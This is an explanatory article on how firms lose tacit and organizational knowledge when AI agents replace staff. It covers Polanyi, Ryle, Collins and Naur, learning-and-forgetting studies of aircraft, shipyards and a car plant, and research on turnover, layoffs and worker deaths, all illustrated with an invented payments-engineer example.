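# Loss of tacit organizational knowledge when firms replace staff with AI agents

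## What tacit organizational knowledge is and where a firm keeps it

Tacit organizational knowledge is what the people in a firm can do or judge but have not put into words. It includes skills, a sense of when a situation calls for an exception, and many ordinary facts that nobody has written down. Codified knowledge, by contrast, is recorded in forms that others can use without its author, such as documents, code, checklists and databases. Philosophers, sociologists, management scholars and computer scientists have studied the distinction since the 1940s, mostly to understand how people learn from one another. It now matters in practice to firms that hand work to AI agents, because an agent starts from what the firm has codified, and the person who held the rest may no longer be there to ask.

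In an invented example, a program at a mid-sized company collects the day's supplier payments and sends them to the bank at one o'clock every night. On the last night of each quarter, an engineer named Marta delays it until about three. She does this because the finance department posts its quarter-end corrections late, sometimes past midnight, and one year the program ran before finance had finished and paid forty suppliers the wrong amounts. The colleague who was on duty with her that night has since left. The program's documentation gives the one o'clock start time but not the exception or the reason for it.

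### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from physical skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. Polanyi argued that people attend to the whole performance and rely on its details without attending to them. Nobody can rely on a detail and attend to it at the same time, so a batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. The details therefore stay tacit while the person is using them.

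Polanyi thought intellectual skills had the same structure. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. He also cited experiments, including one in which psychologists briefly flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before it. Polanyi later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell."

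Marta has some knowledge like this. When she scans the pending payments before releasing the program, she can often tell that something is wrong before she can say what. But she could explain the reason for the delay in two sentences to anyone who asked, so Polanyi's account covers only part of what the company would lose if she left, and possibly the smaller part.

Seventeen years earlier, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a different distinction, between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that nobody can build the second out of the first. His example is a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about how to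 apply maxims wouldn't help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a competent person tends to succeed, but that the explanation does not make its reader competent.

Suppose Marta leaves her successor a note saying that the program must wait until three on the last night of the quarter. One quarter, finance has trouble and is still posting corrections at half past three. A successor who follows the note exactly will send out wrong payments, whereas Marta would have phoned finance before running the program.

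### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

Ryle and Polanyi leave open how much of what Marta knows she could have written down. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from describing it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a group and sharing its standards. Collins illustrated this last kind with a master baker in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

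Relational knowledge is the only kind that is unwritten merely because of circumstance. Collins called it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. He thought science could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, even though the cyclist herself cannot put it into words. He saw no way to make collective knowledge explicit with what people know now, but allowed that some future genius might find one.

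In the payments case, the reason for the quarter-end delay is relational knowledge. Almost nothing in the job is somatic, except perhaps Marta's quick eye for a list that looks wrong. The collective part is easy to overlook. It includes how late a payment can be before a supplier minds, which errors the company treats as embarrassing and which as serious, and whether it is all right to call the finance director at home at two in the morning. Nobody decided these things at a meeting, and they change as the company changes.

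The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins observed that they feel the same to a person who lacks them, who has to spend time with someone who knows in every case. A manager looking at Marta's work from outside therefore cannot tell which parts of her knowledge someone could have learned by questioning her for two hours and which would have taken a year of working beside her.

The relational part of a firm's tacit knowledge may well be large. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) reviews research on why employees don't share what they know, and finds that some conceal it deliberately, but more often they don't know who would benefit, nobody prompts them, or they are too busy. Sundaresan, who works at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, proposes a system in which employees' AI assistants record decisions and reasoning as people work, then exchange these records on request. Sundaresan thinks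 such AI memory can capture only the relational kind of Collins's three kinds of knowledge, and only its "residues", the traces that surface while someone works with an assistant. Sundaresan has a working prototype but has not yet measured whether it helps a firm.

Collins set out his limits before today's large language models existed. These models have learned a good deal of what whole societies share from the text those societies produce, so the limit on collective knowledge may be less strict than he supposed. But a payments team of five people produces very little text, and most of what the team takes for granted is never written down.

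### The places a firm keeps its knowledge

Marta's memory is one store among several. The standard account of the others comes from the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, who in 1991 defined organizational memory as stored information from an organization's history that it can use in present decisions. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, describe the five places, or "retention bins", that Walsh and Ungson distinguished:

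- Individuals, who recollect what happened. Marta remembers the night of the forty wrong payments.
- Culture, meaning how members of the organization think and perceive problems. Her team takes it for granted that the end of a quarter is risky.
- Transformations, the logic by which the firm turns inputs into outputs. The steps for releasing the payments belong here, and so does the habit of waiting.
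- Structure, the roles and divisions through which a firm stores information about its surroundings. The company might put someone from finance on call every quarter end.
- Ecology, the physical workplace. If Marta sits near the finance team, she hears that they are running late without asking.

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner opened a separate line of research on knowledge held by teams, a level between the individual and the culture. Team members develop a shared awareness of who knows what, called transactive memory, which lets them send a question to the right person without everyone having to know the answer. Sundaresan notes that attempts to turn this awareness into a directory tend to fail because someone has to keep it current, and people stop when they get busy.

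For a firm that brings in AI agents, a rougher division into individuals, teams, routines, records and tools is more useful. Agents can read records and operate tools, and they may be able to follow a routine if someone has described it. They learn what only individuals and teams know secondhand or not at all. A firm can also keep a routine while losing the reason for it. If a colleague copies Marta's delay for years without knowing about the corrections, the company keeps the habit but can no longer tell when it stops making sense.

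How much each store holds varies. A study of one car plant found that most of what the plant had learned was not held by its workers. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe and found that those at firms with more standardized procedures reported better organizational memory. Codification accounted for the whole relationship, which suggests that standard procedures help a firm remember by getting people to write things down. The survey cannot establish whether standardized procedures or better memory came first.

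The best-known account of how knowledge moves between people and records is Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's, which in 1995 described four "conversions". In socialization, tacit knowledge passes between people through shared work, as when a junior engineer sits with Marta at quarter end. In externalization, people put tacit knowledge into words or models, as Marta would by writing down her reason. Combination joins pieces of codified knowledge, and internalization turns codified knowledge into personal skill through practice. Their main example is a home bread-making machine from the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita. A software developer apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker, summed up his kneading as a "twisting stretch", and worked with engineers for a year until special ribs inside the machine reproduced the motion. The main criticism is that no conversion took place. *Do we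 really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) argues that people can only show such skill in what they do, and that the phrase did not contain it. Gourlay's *Conceptualizing knowledge creation* finds the evidence for the conversions missing, anecdotal or open to simpler explanations. In his reading, the engineers solved a different problem from the baker's, one that suited a machine. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which defends the theory, places tacit and explicit knowledge along a continuum, which narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. If the critics are right, Matsushita got good bread without acquiring the baker's knowledge, and a firm that automates a job may likewise get the output without the knowledge behind it.

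### The theory behind a program

Marta knows how one technical system behaves, why it works the way it does and what depends on it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of such knowledge in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, with the code and documents as by-products. He used "theory" in Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory of something can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

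Naur listed three abilities that such programmers have and documentation cannot supply. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. Marta, for example, knows that the start time matters because of when finance closes its books. They can also justify why each part is as it is. That justification always ultimately rests on their own judgment, because even a design rule needs someone to decide that it applies. Finally, they can respond well to a request for change, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. If the company bought new accounting software that posted corrections instantly, Marta would know that the delay could be removed.

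His evidence came from cases he had seen himself or heard about from people with firsthand experience. In one, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a particular machine, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed changes that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made that structure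 useless.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. It may go on running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone needs a change and nobody can make it intelligently. New programmers can take over a living program by working closely with people who already understand it. Naur held that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", though he expected the need to be rare, since a new team would usually know something of the old one's thinking. He advised throwing away a dead program's code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than revival, and possibly less.

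A handful of cases cannot show how often programs die this way. Naur's word "impossible" rests on a philosophical argument that people see when a new demand resembles an old one through a sense of similarity that nobody can reduce to rules, just as nobody can write rules for recognizing a face. This is a good argument against relying on rulebooks, but a weaker one against software that learns from examples, which now recognizes faces very well. His point that the theory includes the part of the world the program serves is harder to answer. Even someone highly skilled at reading the payments code could not learn from it that the finance department runs late.

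### AI agents and the forms of substitution

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, code and company software. An agent in charge of the payments program could start it, check that the bank had received the file, investigate errors and write up the result. On the last night of the quarter, it would start the program at one o'clock unless something it could read pointed to the exception or someone had told it to ask.

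Substitution here means giving agents work that staff used to do. Firms do this in three ways, which affect tacit knowledge differently. In a layoff, the firm chooses who leaves and when, and several people who know the same system may leave in the same week with little time or reason to explain what they know.

With unfilled vacancies, people leave when they choose to, and the firm gives their work to agents. Departures are more spread out, and the firm can usually ask questions during a notice period. But Marta has no successor to sit beside her for a quarter end or two, so she can pass on only what she manages to write or say to whoever sets up the agent.

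In a hiring freeze, the firm dismisses no one but stops hiring, often at the junior level, and agents do the work that new people would have done. Marta still delays the program every quarter, and the company notices no loss. But no newcomer works alongside her, which Naur considered necessary for passing on a program's theory, so the number of people who understand the system can only fall.

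## How fast a firm's experience decays

When an experienced employee leaves, a company usually has no simple way to measure what it has lost. Factories can come closer because they make the same product many times and record the hours or defects for each unit. Economists have used these records to estimate organizational forgetting, the decline over time in the benefit a firm draws from its past experience. Their estimates range from almost no loss to a loss of a quarter of the firm's experience every month. Much of the dispute is about whether production got worse because the firm had forgotten something or for a more ordinary reason.

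### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed that a factory needed less labor for each airplane as the number it had built went up. Economists write this pattern, the learning curve, as

L = A·E^θ

L is the labor needed to make one unit, such as the hours to build one plane. E is the firm's experience, which in the original version is the number of units it has made so far. A is the labor for the first unit, and θ (theta) is a negative number that sets how steeply labor falls. Each doubling of experience multiplies labor by 2^θ. With θ = -0.32, labor falls by 20% per doubling, which engineers came to treat as a rule of thumb. If the first plane takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51.

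Experience never shrinks in this version. A plane from twenty years ago counts as much as one from last month, even if everyone who worked on it has retired. In a 1990 study of wartime shipyards, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple let experience decay:

E(t+1) = δ·E(t) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the number of units the firm makes in month t, and δ (delta) is the retention rate, the share of the stock of experience that remains from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm loses no experience and the model reduces to the original curve. If δ is 0.9, a tenth of the stock disappears every month and only new production can replace it.

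δ combines the losses that occur when people quit or retire, managers move them to other jobs, those who stay get out of practice, and routines lapse when nobody uses them. The equation includes output but no staff data, so an estimate of δ can show that experience is decaying but not who or what lost it.

Forgetting is also hard to detect when production is steady. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) points out that data from the smooth production runs of military aircraft might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting as well as a 25% rate with some. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs data from a factory whose output rose and fell sharply.

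### Lockheed's L-1011

Benkard studied the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984. The plane competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in a volatile market, and Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. Benkard had complete data on labor hours for all but the last 12 of the 250 planes built.

The standard learning curve, which assumes no forgetting, fitted the labor hours for Lockheed's first 112 planes very well but fitted the whole production run badly. Plane 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours rose, reaching a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980.

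When Benkard let experience decay in the model, about three-quarters of the unexplained variation disappeared, and the fitted curve followed both the fall in hours and the later rise. The preferred estimate of δ was 0.96 a month, so 61% of the experience a firm has at the start of a year is left at the end (0.96^12). The estimate of θ was -0.63, so doubling the remaining experience cut labor by roughly 35%.

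Benkard thought workers held most of the experience. Building an aircraft takes a great deal of labor, and a team may spend up to four weeks on a single assembly, so workers repeat some tasks only rarely. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back when orders recovered. The union contract added to the problem by letting senior workers claim better jobs when they opened and displace junior workers during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

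Experience was also partly specific to the model. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other, even though Lockheed built both in the same plants. By that estimate, the first -500 took about 25% more labor than another plane of the older type would have. A firm that moves its staff to related work may therefore preserve only part of what they knew about the original job.

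Benkard tested several other explanations for the rising hours. The machinists' union had struck for the last three months of 1977, but production was already very low then, and the strike explained little. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll through the slump, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. Changes in wages and materials prices, the cost of speeding up the line, and the cost of making two versions of the plane at once explained little more once his model included forgetting. But Benkard had almost no data on materials, so he couldn't check directly whether parts had arrived on time.

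### What a retention rate of 0.96 implies

Suppose a factory has built up experience worth 100 planes and then stops for a year. With δ = 0.96, about 61 planes' worth is left. When work restarts, each plane takes 0.61^-0.63 times as much labor as before, or about 36% more. On the original learning curve, the pause would not have raised the labor needed per plane.

Decay also limits how much experience a firm can build up. A factory that makes the same number of planes every month adds that number to its stock of experience and loses 4% of the stock. The stock stops growing at 25 months' worth of production, when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. If the firm then halves its output permanently, its experience eventually halves too, and labor per plane ends up about 55% higher.

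Recovery is slow for the same reason. When a factory returns to its old rate of output after a year's pause, the remaining gap in its experience shrinks by only 4% a month. A year after the restart, each plane would still take about 19% more labor than before the pause. Benkard inferred that a recession could hold down productivity well after output had recovered.

### Shipyards and pizza franchises

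Argote, Beckman and Epple found much faster decay in the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard retained about 75% to 85% of its experience from one month to the next, which would leave an idle yard with 3% to 14% after a year. Hiring and departures did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity, so the researchers could not link the loss of experience to staff turnover.

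Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original records in the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a different ship may slow down without having forgotten anything. His rates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier estimates, and he concluded that they might well be zero. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay that quotes the physicist César Hidalgo's 2025 book on knowledge, puts Thompson's figures at 3% to 6% a month. At those rates, 48% to 69% of a yard's experience would remain after a year, a range that includes Benkard's estimate for Lockheed.

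In 1995 Eric Darr, Argote and Epple reported forgetting in pizza franchises, which suggests that forgetting is not limited to heavy manufacturing. Benkard puts the franchises' retention rate in the same range as the shipyards', 0.75 to 0.85, but doesn't say whether the rate is weekly or monthly, so it can't safely be converted to a yearly figure.

Thompson's revision points to a weakness in the method. When production slows after a long run of improvement, the equation can fit the slowdown only with a lower δ, so any cause the researcher has left out will look like forgetting.

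### Lost experience or missing parts

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that this had happened with the L-1011. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, where they analyzed the cost of building the company's MD-80 airliner. Clement (2011) describes their argument in *Is forgetting a problem?*

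They first compared labor costs before and after strikes at both companies. During a strike, supervisors and managers did the line workers' jobs, which kept their own knowledge in use. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal. From this they concluded that individual workers had got somewhat rusty and that the organizations had forgotten little or nothing.

The strike is weaker evidence against Benkard's estimate than it looks, because his estimate also implies a small effect. If a firm retains 96% of its experience each month (δ = 0.96), three months without any production would raise labor per plane by only about 8%, and less if managers kept the line moving. The quick return to normal is harder to reconcile with his estimate, since in his equation only 4% of the remaining gap in experience closes each month. Most of the same people also come back after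 a strike, so it provides little evidence of what happens when they leave for good.

Their second argument is stronger. They built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Groundings matter because an airline may insist on taking a replacement part from an unfinished plane on the assembly line. The model tracked the MD-80's actual costs closely, including a period when costs rose as the company stepped up production to meet new orders. Benkard had also seen costs rise with output at Lockheed, but they could explain the MD-80's increase without assuming any forgetting.

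They then applied the model to the L-1011 and found that forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had estimated. But they had no records of Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Their work shows that missing parts can produce a rise like Lockheed's, and that estimates of forgetting shrink when a model allows for them. It remains uncertain how much of Lockheed's rise came from missing parts and how much from forgetting. The two may also have occurred together, because when orders pick up after a slump, suppliers are rebuilding their workforces at the same time as the factory they supply.

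The effects of lost experience and interrupted supplies are hard to separate in a later strike. *The Cost of Upstream Strikes* examines an aircraft plant whose supplier's workers went on strike. Assembly costs at the plant rose by 47% during the strike, which is strong evidence that interrupted supplies can matter a great deal. But the plant began mass layoffs 26 days after the strike started, and its costs stayed high for months. By then it may have been short of experienced people as well as parts.

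### Where a car plant kept what it had learned

All these studies infer forgetting from output. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses more detailed data, a year of records from an assembly plant that made nearly 200,000 cars. The records include the time and any defect for several hundred operations on each car. The plant had just redesigned its car, rearranged its assembly line and put its workers into teams, so everyone was learning a new job. Defects fell from about 70 per car to 20 in the first eight weeks, and to around 10 by the end of the year.

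Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had trained by watching the first shift for a week. They made slightly fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and over the year their defect rate was on average 5% to 10% lower. If the plant's improvement had depended on the knowledge and skill of the first shift's workers, the new workers should have started with far more defects. They could have learned a great deal in their week of watching, but even perfect copying would only have brought them level with the first shift.

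A fifth of the workstations produced more than 80% of the defects. Nearly two-thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second shift in the same week. Different people were making mistakes at the same stations, which also suggests that the cause lay in the tools, the parts or the way the plant organized the work.

In a third test, Levitt and colleagues found that defects rose slightly when more workers were absent. They estimated that if absences had stayed at the level of the plant's better weeks, average defects would have been only 0.6% to 1.3% lower. They concluded that much of the plant's learning was in its equipment and organization. For example, each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round and fixed those that were worth the cost. Once they had changed a tool or a procedure, the next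 worker didn't need to know what had been wrong with the old one.

Levitt and colleagues estimated that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its stock of experience every week, which would leave only 3% to 20% after a 45-week model year without new production. They put little weight on this estimate because allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit. The weekly estimate is also too imprecise to rule out zero forgetting, though the daily one is more precise. If the decay was real, most of it did not come from workers being away, since the link between absences and retention was small.

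These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a firm's experience leaves with its staff, but the plant never lost the people who had worked out how to build the car. The first shift was still there when the second arrived, as were the engineers and managers who read the whiteboards. An absent worker usually comes back within days, and in a team that rotates its tasks someone else can cover. Levitt and colleagues therefore showed that new people can join a working organization with little disruption, though they note that they studied only one plant in one year. Studies of departures and layoffs test more directly what happens when an organization lets go of its experienced people.

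### What decides whether experience leaves with people

The differences between the car plant and the aircraft factory probably matter. A shift at the car plant could make more than 2,000 cars a week, so a badly designed step caused trouble hundreds of times before the managers' next visit, and fixing it helped immediately. Lockheed never made more than 42 planes in a year. Its processes changed little once production was under way, and improvement came mostly from workers getting better at their tasks. Benkard expected learning to take a different form in industries such as chemicals and semiconductors, where engineers keep adjusting the process.

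The most important factor seems to be whether someone turns what staff discover into a better tool, part or procedure while those staff are still there to explain it. This is easier when a problem recurs often enough for people to notice it and has a general fix. It also depends on managers looking for such problems. Defects at the car plant fell because managers used its records to make changes, not because more cars had passed through it.

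Staff turnover also seems to affect how fast experience decays, though the evidence is less clear. Benkard observed that aircraft, ships and franchises, the three industries where researchers had found forgetting by then, all relied heavily on labor and individual workers' learning, and had relatively high turnover. He hypothesized that these traits contributed to forgetting but had no staffing data to test this. He also suggested that a firm could retain more of its experience, for example by keeping workers through a slump or arranging to rehire them afterward.

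*"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*, by Cottrill Research, describes a study of more than 2,700 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to carmakers, in which forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains from learning by doing. One of the researchers said that firms often see an improvement at a supplier slowly fade, and attributed this to the loss of organizational knowledge.

Knowledge that a firm has built into its equipment fits the work as it was at the time, so a plant can run on it for a long time but needs people who can learn when the product changes. When the car plant introduced two more versions of its car, defects on each began high, even though the workers, tools and whiteboards were in place. The third version still had about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks of the year, against about 8 for the others. While the plant was starting up the third version,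 defects on the first rose by almost 30%, perhaps because the people who solved problems were busy elsewhere.

### Why rare repairs are different

Learning curves measure a firm's average result on repeated work, but much of the knowledge at issue when AI agents replace staff concerns rare events. Marta's payments program runs every night, and she has to delay it four times a year. If the company plotted errors per run, the curve would look excellent for up to three months after she left.

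People also get little practice at such tasks. As an illustration, if Lockheed's retention rate applied to them, someone who did a job every month would level off at 25 repetitions' worth of experience, and someone who did it once a year would never get past 2.6. Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989) gives some reason to expect this sort of loss in individuals. He paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then brought them back up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time they had been away explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. How fast they had learned made no difference.

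But much of what Marta knows doesn't fade gradually like a mechanical skill. She still remembers perfectly well why the payments must wait, and the company will lose that knowledge all at once when she leaves. A retention rate averages the losses of hundreds of people doing overlapping jobs, so it is a poor guide to the loss of something only one person knows.

The equation also counts every unit of output as experience for the firm, which is reasonable when staff do the work. If an agent runs the payments program, q stays the same and the firm's calculated experience holds steady, but the engineers who would have to step in have stopped practicing. Their own q is zero, as if the factory had closed. The agent's logs may preserve some of what happens each night, but reading about a run doesn't give engineers the same practice as being responsible for one. To track its ability to diagnose faults,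 the firm would need to measure how often its people still do the work, which production figures no longer show.

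## What happens when experienced staff leave

New workers could step into the car plant because the people who had worked out how to build the car were still there. When such people leave for good, the harm can extend well beyond their own jobs. Researchers have studied this harm through interviews with software developers, the personnel records of small firms and the editing histories of large programs. Departures usually do some harm in these studies, but the estimates range from a barely noticeable effect on profits to a cost of more than two years' salary for a single worker.

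### How one departure spreads

If Marta takes a job elsewhere, her colleagues still have the payments program but can no longer find out why it works the way it does. Robillard, in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies about times when they lacked information that only a few people had ever held. Those who had inherited a system often had to guess what its author had meant the code to do. When a customer complained that a feature behaved wrongly, sometimes nobody could tell whether it was a fault or the original design, because the code showed only what the system did.

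Colleagues also lose the person they used to ask. Good documents can make up for this, but one developer needed the expert's help to find them, and another discovered that a former colleague's recordings had disappeared when the company cleaned up his files. How bad the loss was depended on whether the person had gone for good, how much warning there had been, and whether anyone could still reach them. One recent retiree left his contact details and used his free time to write down what his successors should know. But some developers who had only moved to another team remembered nothing about features they had built ten years earlier. Other developers were reluctant to bother a former colleague unless they had to.

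People can lose tacit knowledge without leaving. At one company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours of work a month. The team stayed, but later realized they had forgotten things they had never written down.

Marta's departure would also break a link between two teams. She phones finance when the corrections are late, and finance knows to phone her. After she leaves, finance may not know whom to warn, and the engineers may not know to ask. Robillard's interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts like hers. One had reached an expert through a chain of acquaintances in another country, and said the best way to build such contacts was to send three or four colleagues to the other team for two weeks.

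When experienced staff leave, those who remain have to do their own work while piecing together what the leavers knew. After an incomplete handover, one developer worked more than eight hours a day for three or four days just to understand where a problem lay. Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* mentions a larger case from the 1990s, when many experienced mechanics left Delta Air Lines. Delta saved on staff costs at first, but the remaining mechanics worked less efficiently, total costs rose, and customers were less satisfied.

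Robillard's interviews explain how a departure does harm, but they can't show how often, because he recruited his interviewees through personal contacts and asked them specifically about missing information.

### Resignations after a layoff

Layoffs also tend to increase resignations. *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008) found that organizations in several industries had higher rates of voluntary departure after cutting staff. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* reports that a 1% cut in the workforce led to a 31% rise in resignations the next year. At a firm of 1,000 people that normally has 100 resignations a year, laying off 10 people would therefore lead to about 31 more resignations. Larger layoffs need not raise resignations in proportion.

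Trevor and Nyberg attributed the link between layoffs and later resignations partly to employees becoming less committed to the organization. Resignations rose less where employees considered the firm's procedures fair, or where its personnel practices tied them closely to the organization. They rose more where the firm invested in career development, perhaps because skills that help people advance also help them find another job.

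A firm may lose more knowledge through resignations after a layoff than through the layoff itself. Managers can spare the one engineer who understands the payments program, but that engineer may still quit afterward, and the people other employers most want can leave most easily. The Montreal Gazette's *Layoffs could launch stampede of staffers* quotes Trevor and Nyberg's remark that firms that lay people off "may subsequently find themselves understaffed."

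Some of the rise is probably due to business decline, since staff at a struggling company have reasons to leave even without layoffs. Their commitment is also likely to fall as the company's prospects worsen. A firm that cuts jobs for AI while its business is growing might see fewer resignations than these figures imply, or more if the remaining staff conclude that their own jobs are next.

### Turnover and performance across firms

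*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) is one of the main meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on whether departures hurt a firm's results. It measures the relationship as a correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Boudreau, summarizing its 48 studies for finance executives, gives a correlation of only -.03 between turnover and profits, meaning that turnover explains about 0.1% of the differences in profit. The correlation was -.10 for customer service and -.12 for quality and safety.

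If turnover and quality both follow a bell curve, a correlation of -.12 between them means that a firm with above-average turnover has about a 46% chance of above-average quality, compared with 54% for a firm with below-average turnover. The chances of above-average profits are 49% and 51%, respectively.

The weaker effect on profits makes sense, because staff directly control how well they serve a customer or check a part, while profits also depend on prices, competitors and the economy. Hancock and colleagues found that turnover affected financial results through these more direct outcomes. The relationship for managers (-.08) was also somewhat stronger than the one for profits.

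Another meta-analysis from 2013, by Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, found a larger average correlation of -.15. The result most relevant to replacing staff with AI agents is that the correlation varied with how people left. It was -.15 for resignations and -.17 for staff cuts, but almost zero (-.01) for individual dismissals. Firms mostly dismiss people who are doing badly, so they lose less than in staff cuts, which also remove capable people.

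None of these correlations can show which came first. A firm that is losing customers lays people off and performs badly, and the layoffs may contribute little to the poor performance. Studies of downsizing have the same problem. *Causes and effects of employee downsizing* (Datta, Guthrie and colleagues, 2010), a review of that research, found contradictory results and methodological problems.

Some turnover may also help. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, list two reasons researchers have proposed: the people who leave are often the least satisfied, and newcomers bring ideas to a team whose knowledge has become narrow or out of date. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2017), in *Collective turnover*, pooled 159 studies and found a curved relationship between turnover and performance, so each extra departure does not have the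 same effect. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one public agency, found that performance on tasks with detailed rules improved as turnover rose from a low level, then got worse as it rose further.

Firms gain less from turnover when they lay off staff and give the work to AI agents, because the gain comes largely from new people and these firms hire no replacements. An agent may bring a great deal of general knowledge from its training, including practices the old team had never heard of. But it won't have recent experience at a competitor or ask colleagues informally why things are done a certain way.

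### When a colleague dies unexpectedly

Researchers can separate the effect of a departure from the effect of a firm's troubles only if people leave for reasons unrelated to the firm. For this reason, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied sudden deaths in their paper *How Substitutable Are Workers?* They used German Social Security records to identify about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees in which a worker had died. They left out workers who had been in the hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years, because their firms could have prepared for the death. The study compared the remaining firms with similar ones in which nobody had died that year. Wages in the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand, which makes it more likely that the death caused any later difference.

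The records contain wages but not output, so the researchers inferred the loss from what firms paid the remaining workers. In the year after a death, the surviving colleagues earned about 0.6% more and became more likely to stay at the firm. Their pay would have stayed the same if the firm could easily have hired someone just as good as the worker who died, so firms were evidently willing to pay more to keep people they could not easily replace. Over five years, the extra pay for all the remaining workers came to about €4,241 per firm, or 13% of what the average deceased worker had earned in a year.

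Most of the extra pay went to colleagues in the same broad occupation, who could take over some of the dead worker's tasks. Pay also rose more where few people in the local labor market had the dead worker's skills. But when a manager or highly skilled specialist died, people in other occupations at the firm earned less than they otherwise would have. Their work seems to have been worth less without the person they had depended on. If so, the wage records roughly measure the effect on colleagues of losing the person they used to ask.

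Jäger and colleagues used an economic model to estimate from these wage changes that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. Surveys of what firms spend on recruiting, hiring and training usually give about one month's pay, or roughly 8% of an annual salary. The model also includes costs that don't appear as expenses in a personnel budget, such as the loss of firm-specific skills and the raises needed to keep others from leaving.

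The researchers checked other explanations for the survivors' higher pay. If survivors had earned more because the workplace had become sadder or seemed more dangerous, they should also have been more likely to quit, but they were less likely to. They may have worked longer hours. Data on hours are limited, but the lower estimate of 65% allows for this. Promotions to fill the gap could account for some of the raises. The estimate also covers all the difficulties of replacing someone, including but not limited to lost tacit knowledge, and one death affects a firm of fewer than 30 people far more than a large company.

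After these deaths, the remaining workers were more likely to stay, whereas after the layoffs that Trevor and Nyberg studied, they were more likely to leave. A small firm that has lost someone it wanted to keep offers the others more to stay. A firm that has just cut jobs to save money is unlikely to do so, and its staff have reason to worry about their own jobs. The German estimate may therefore understate the cost per person of a layoff, at least when the person knew something the firm still needs. It could also overstate the cost of replacing a worker with an agent if the agent takes over most of the work at once, because the firm then doesn't need to recruit or train anyone.

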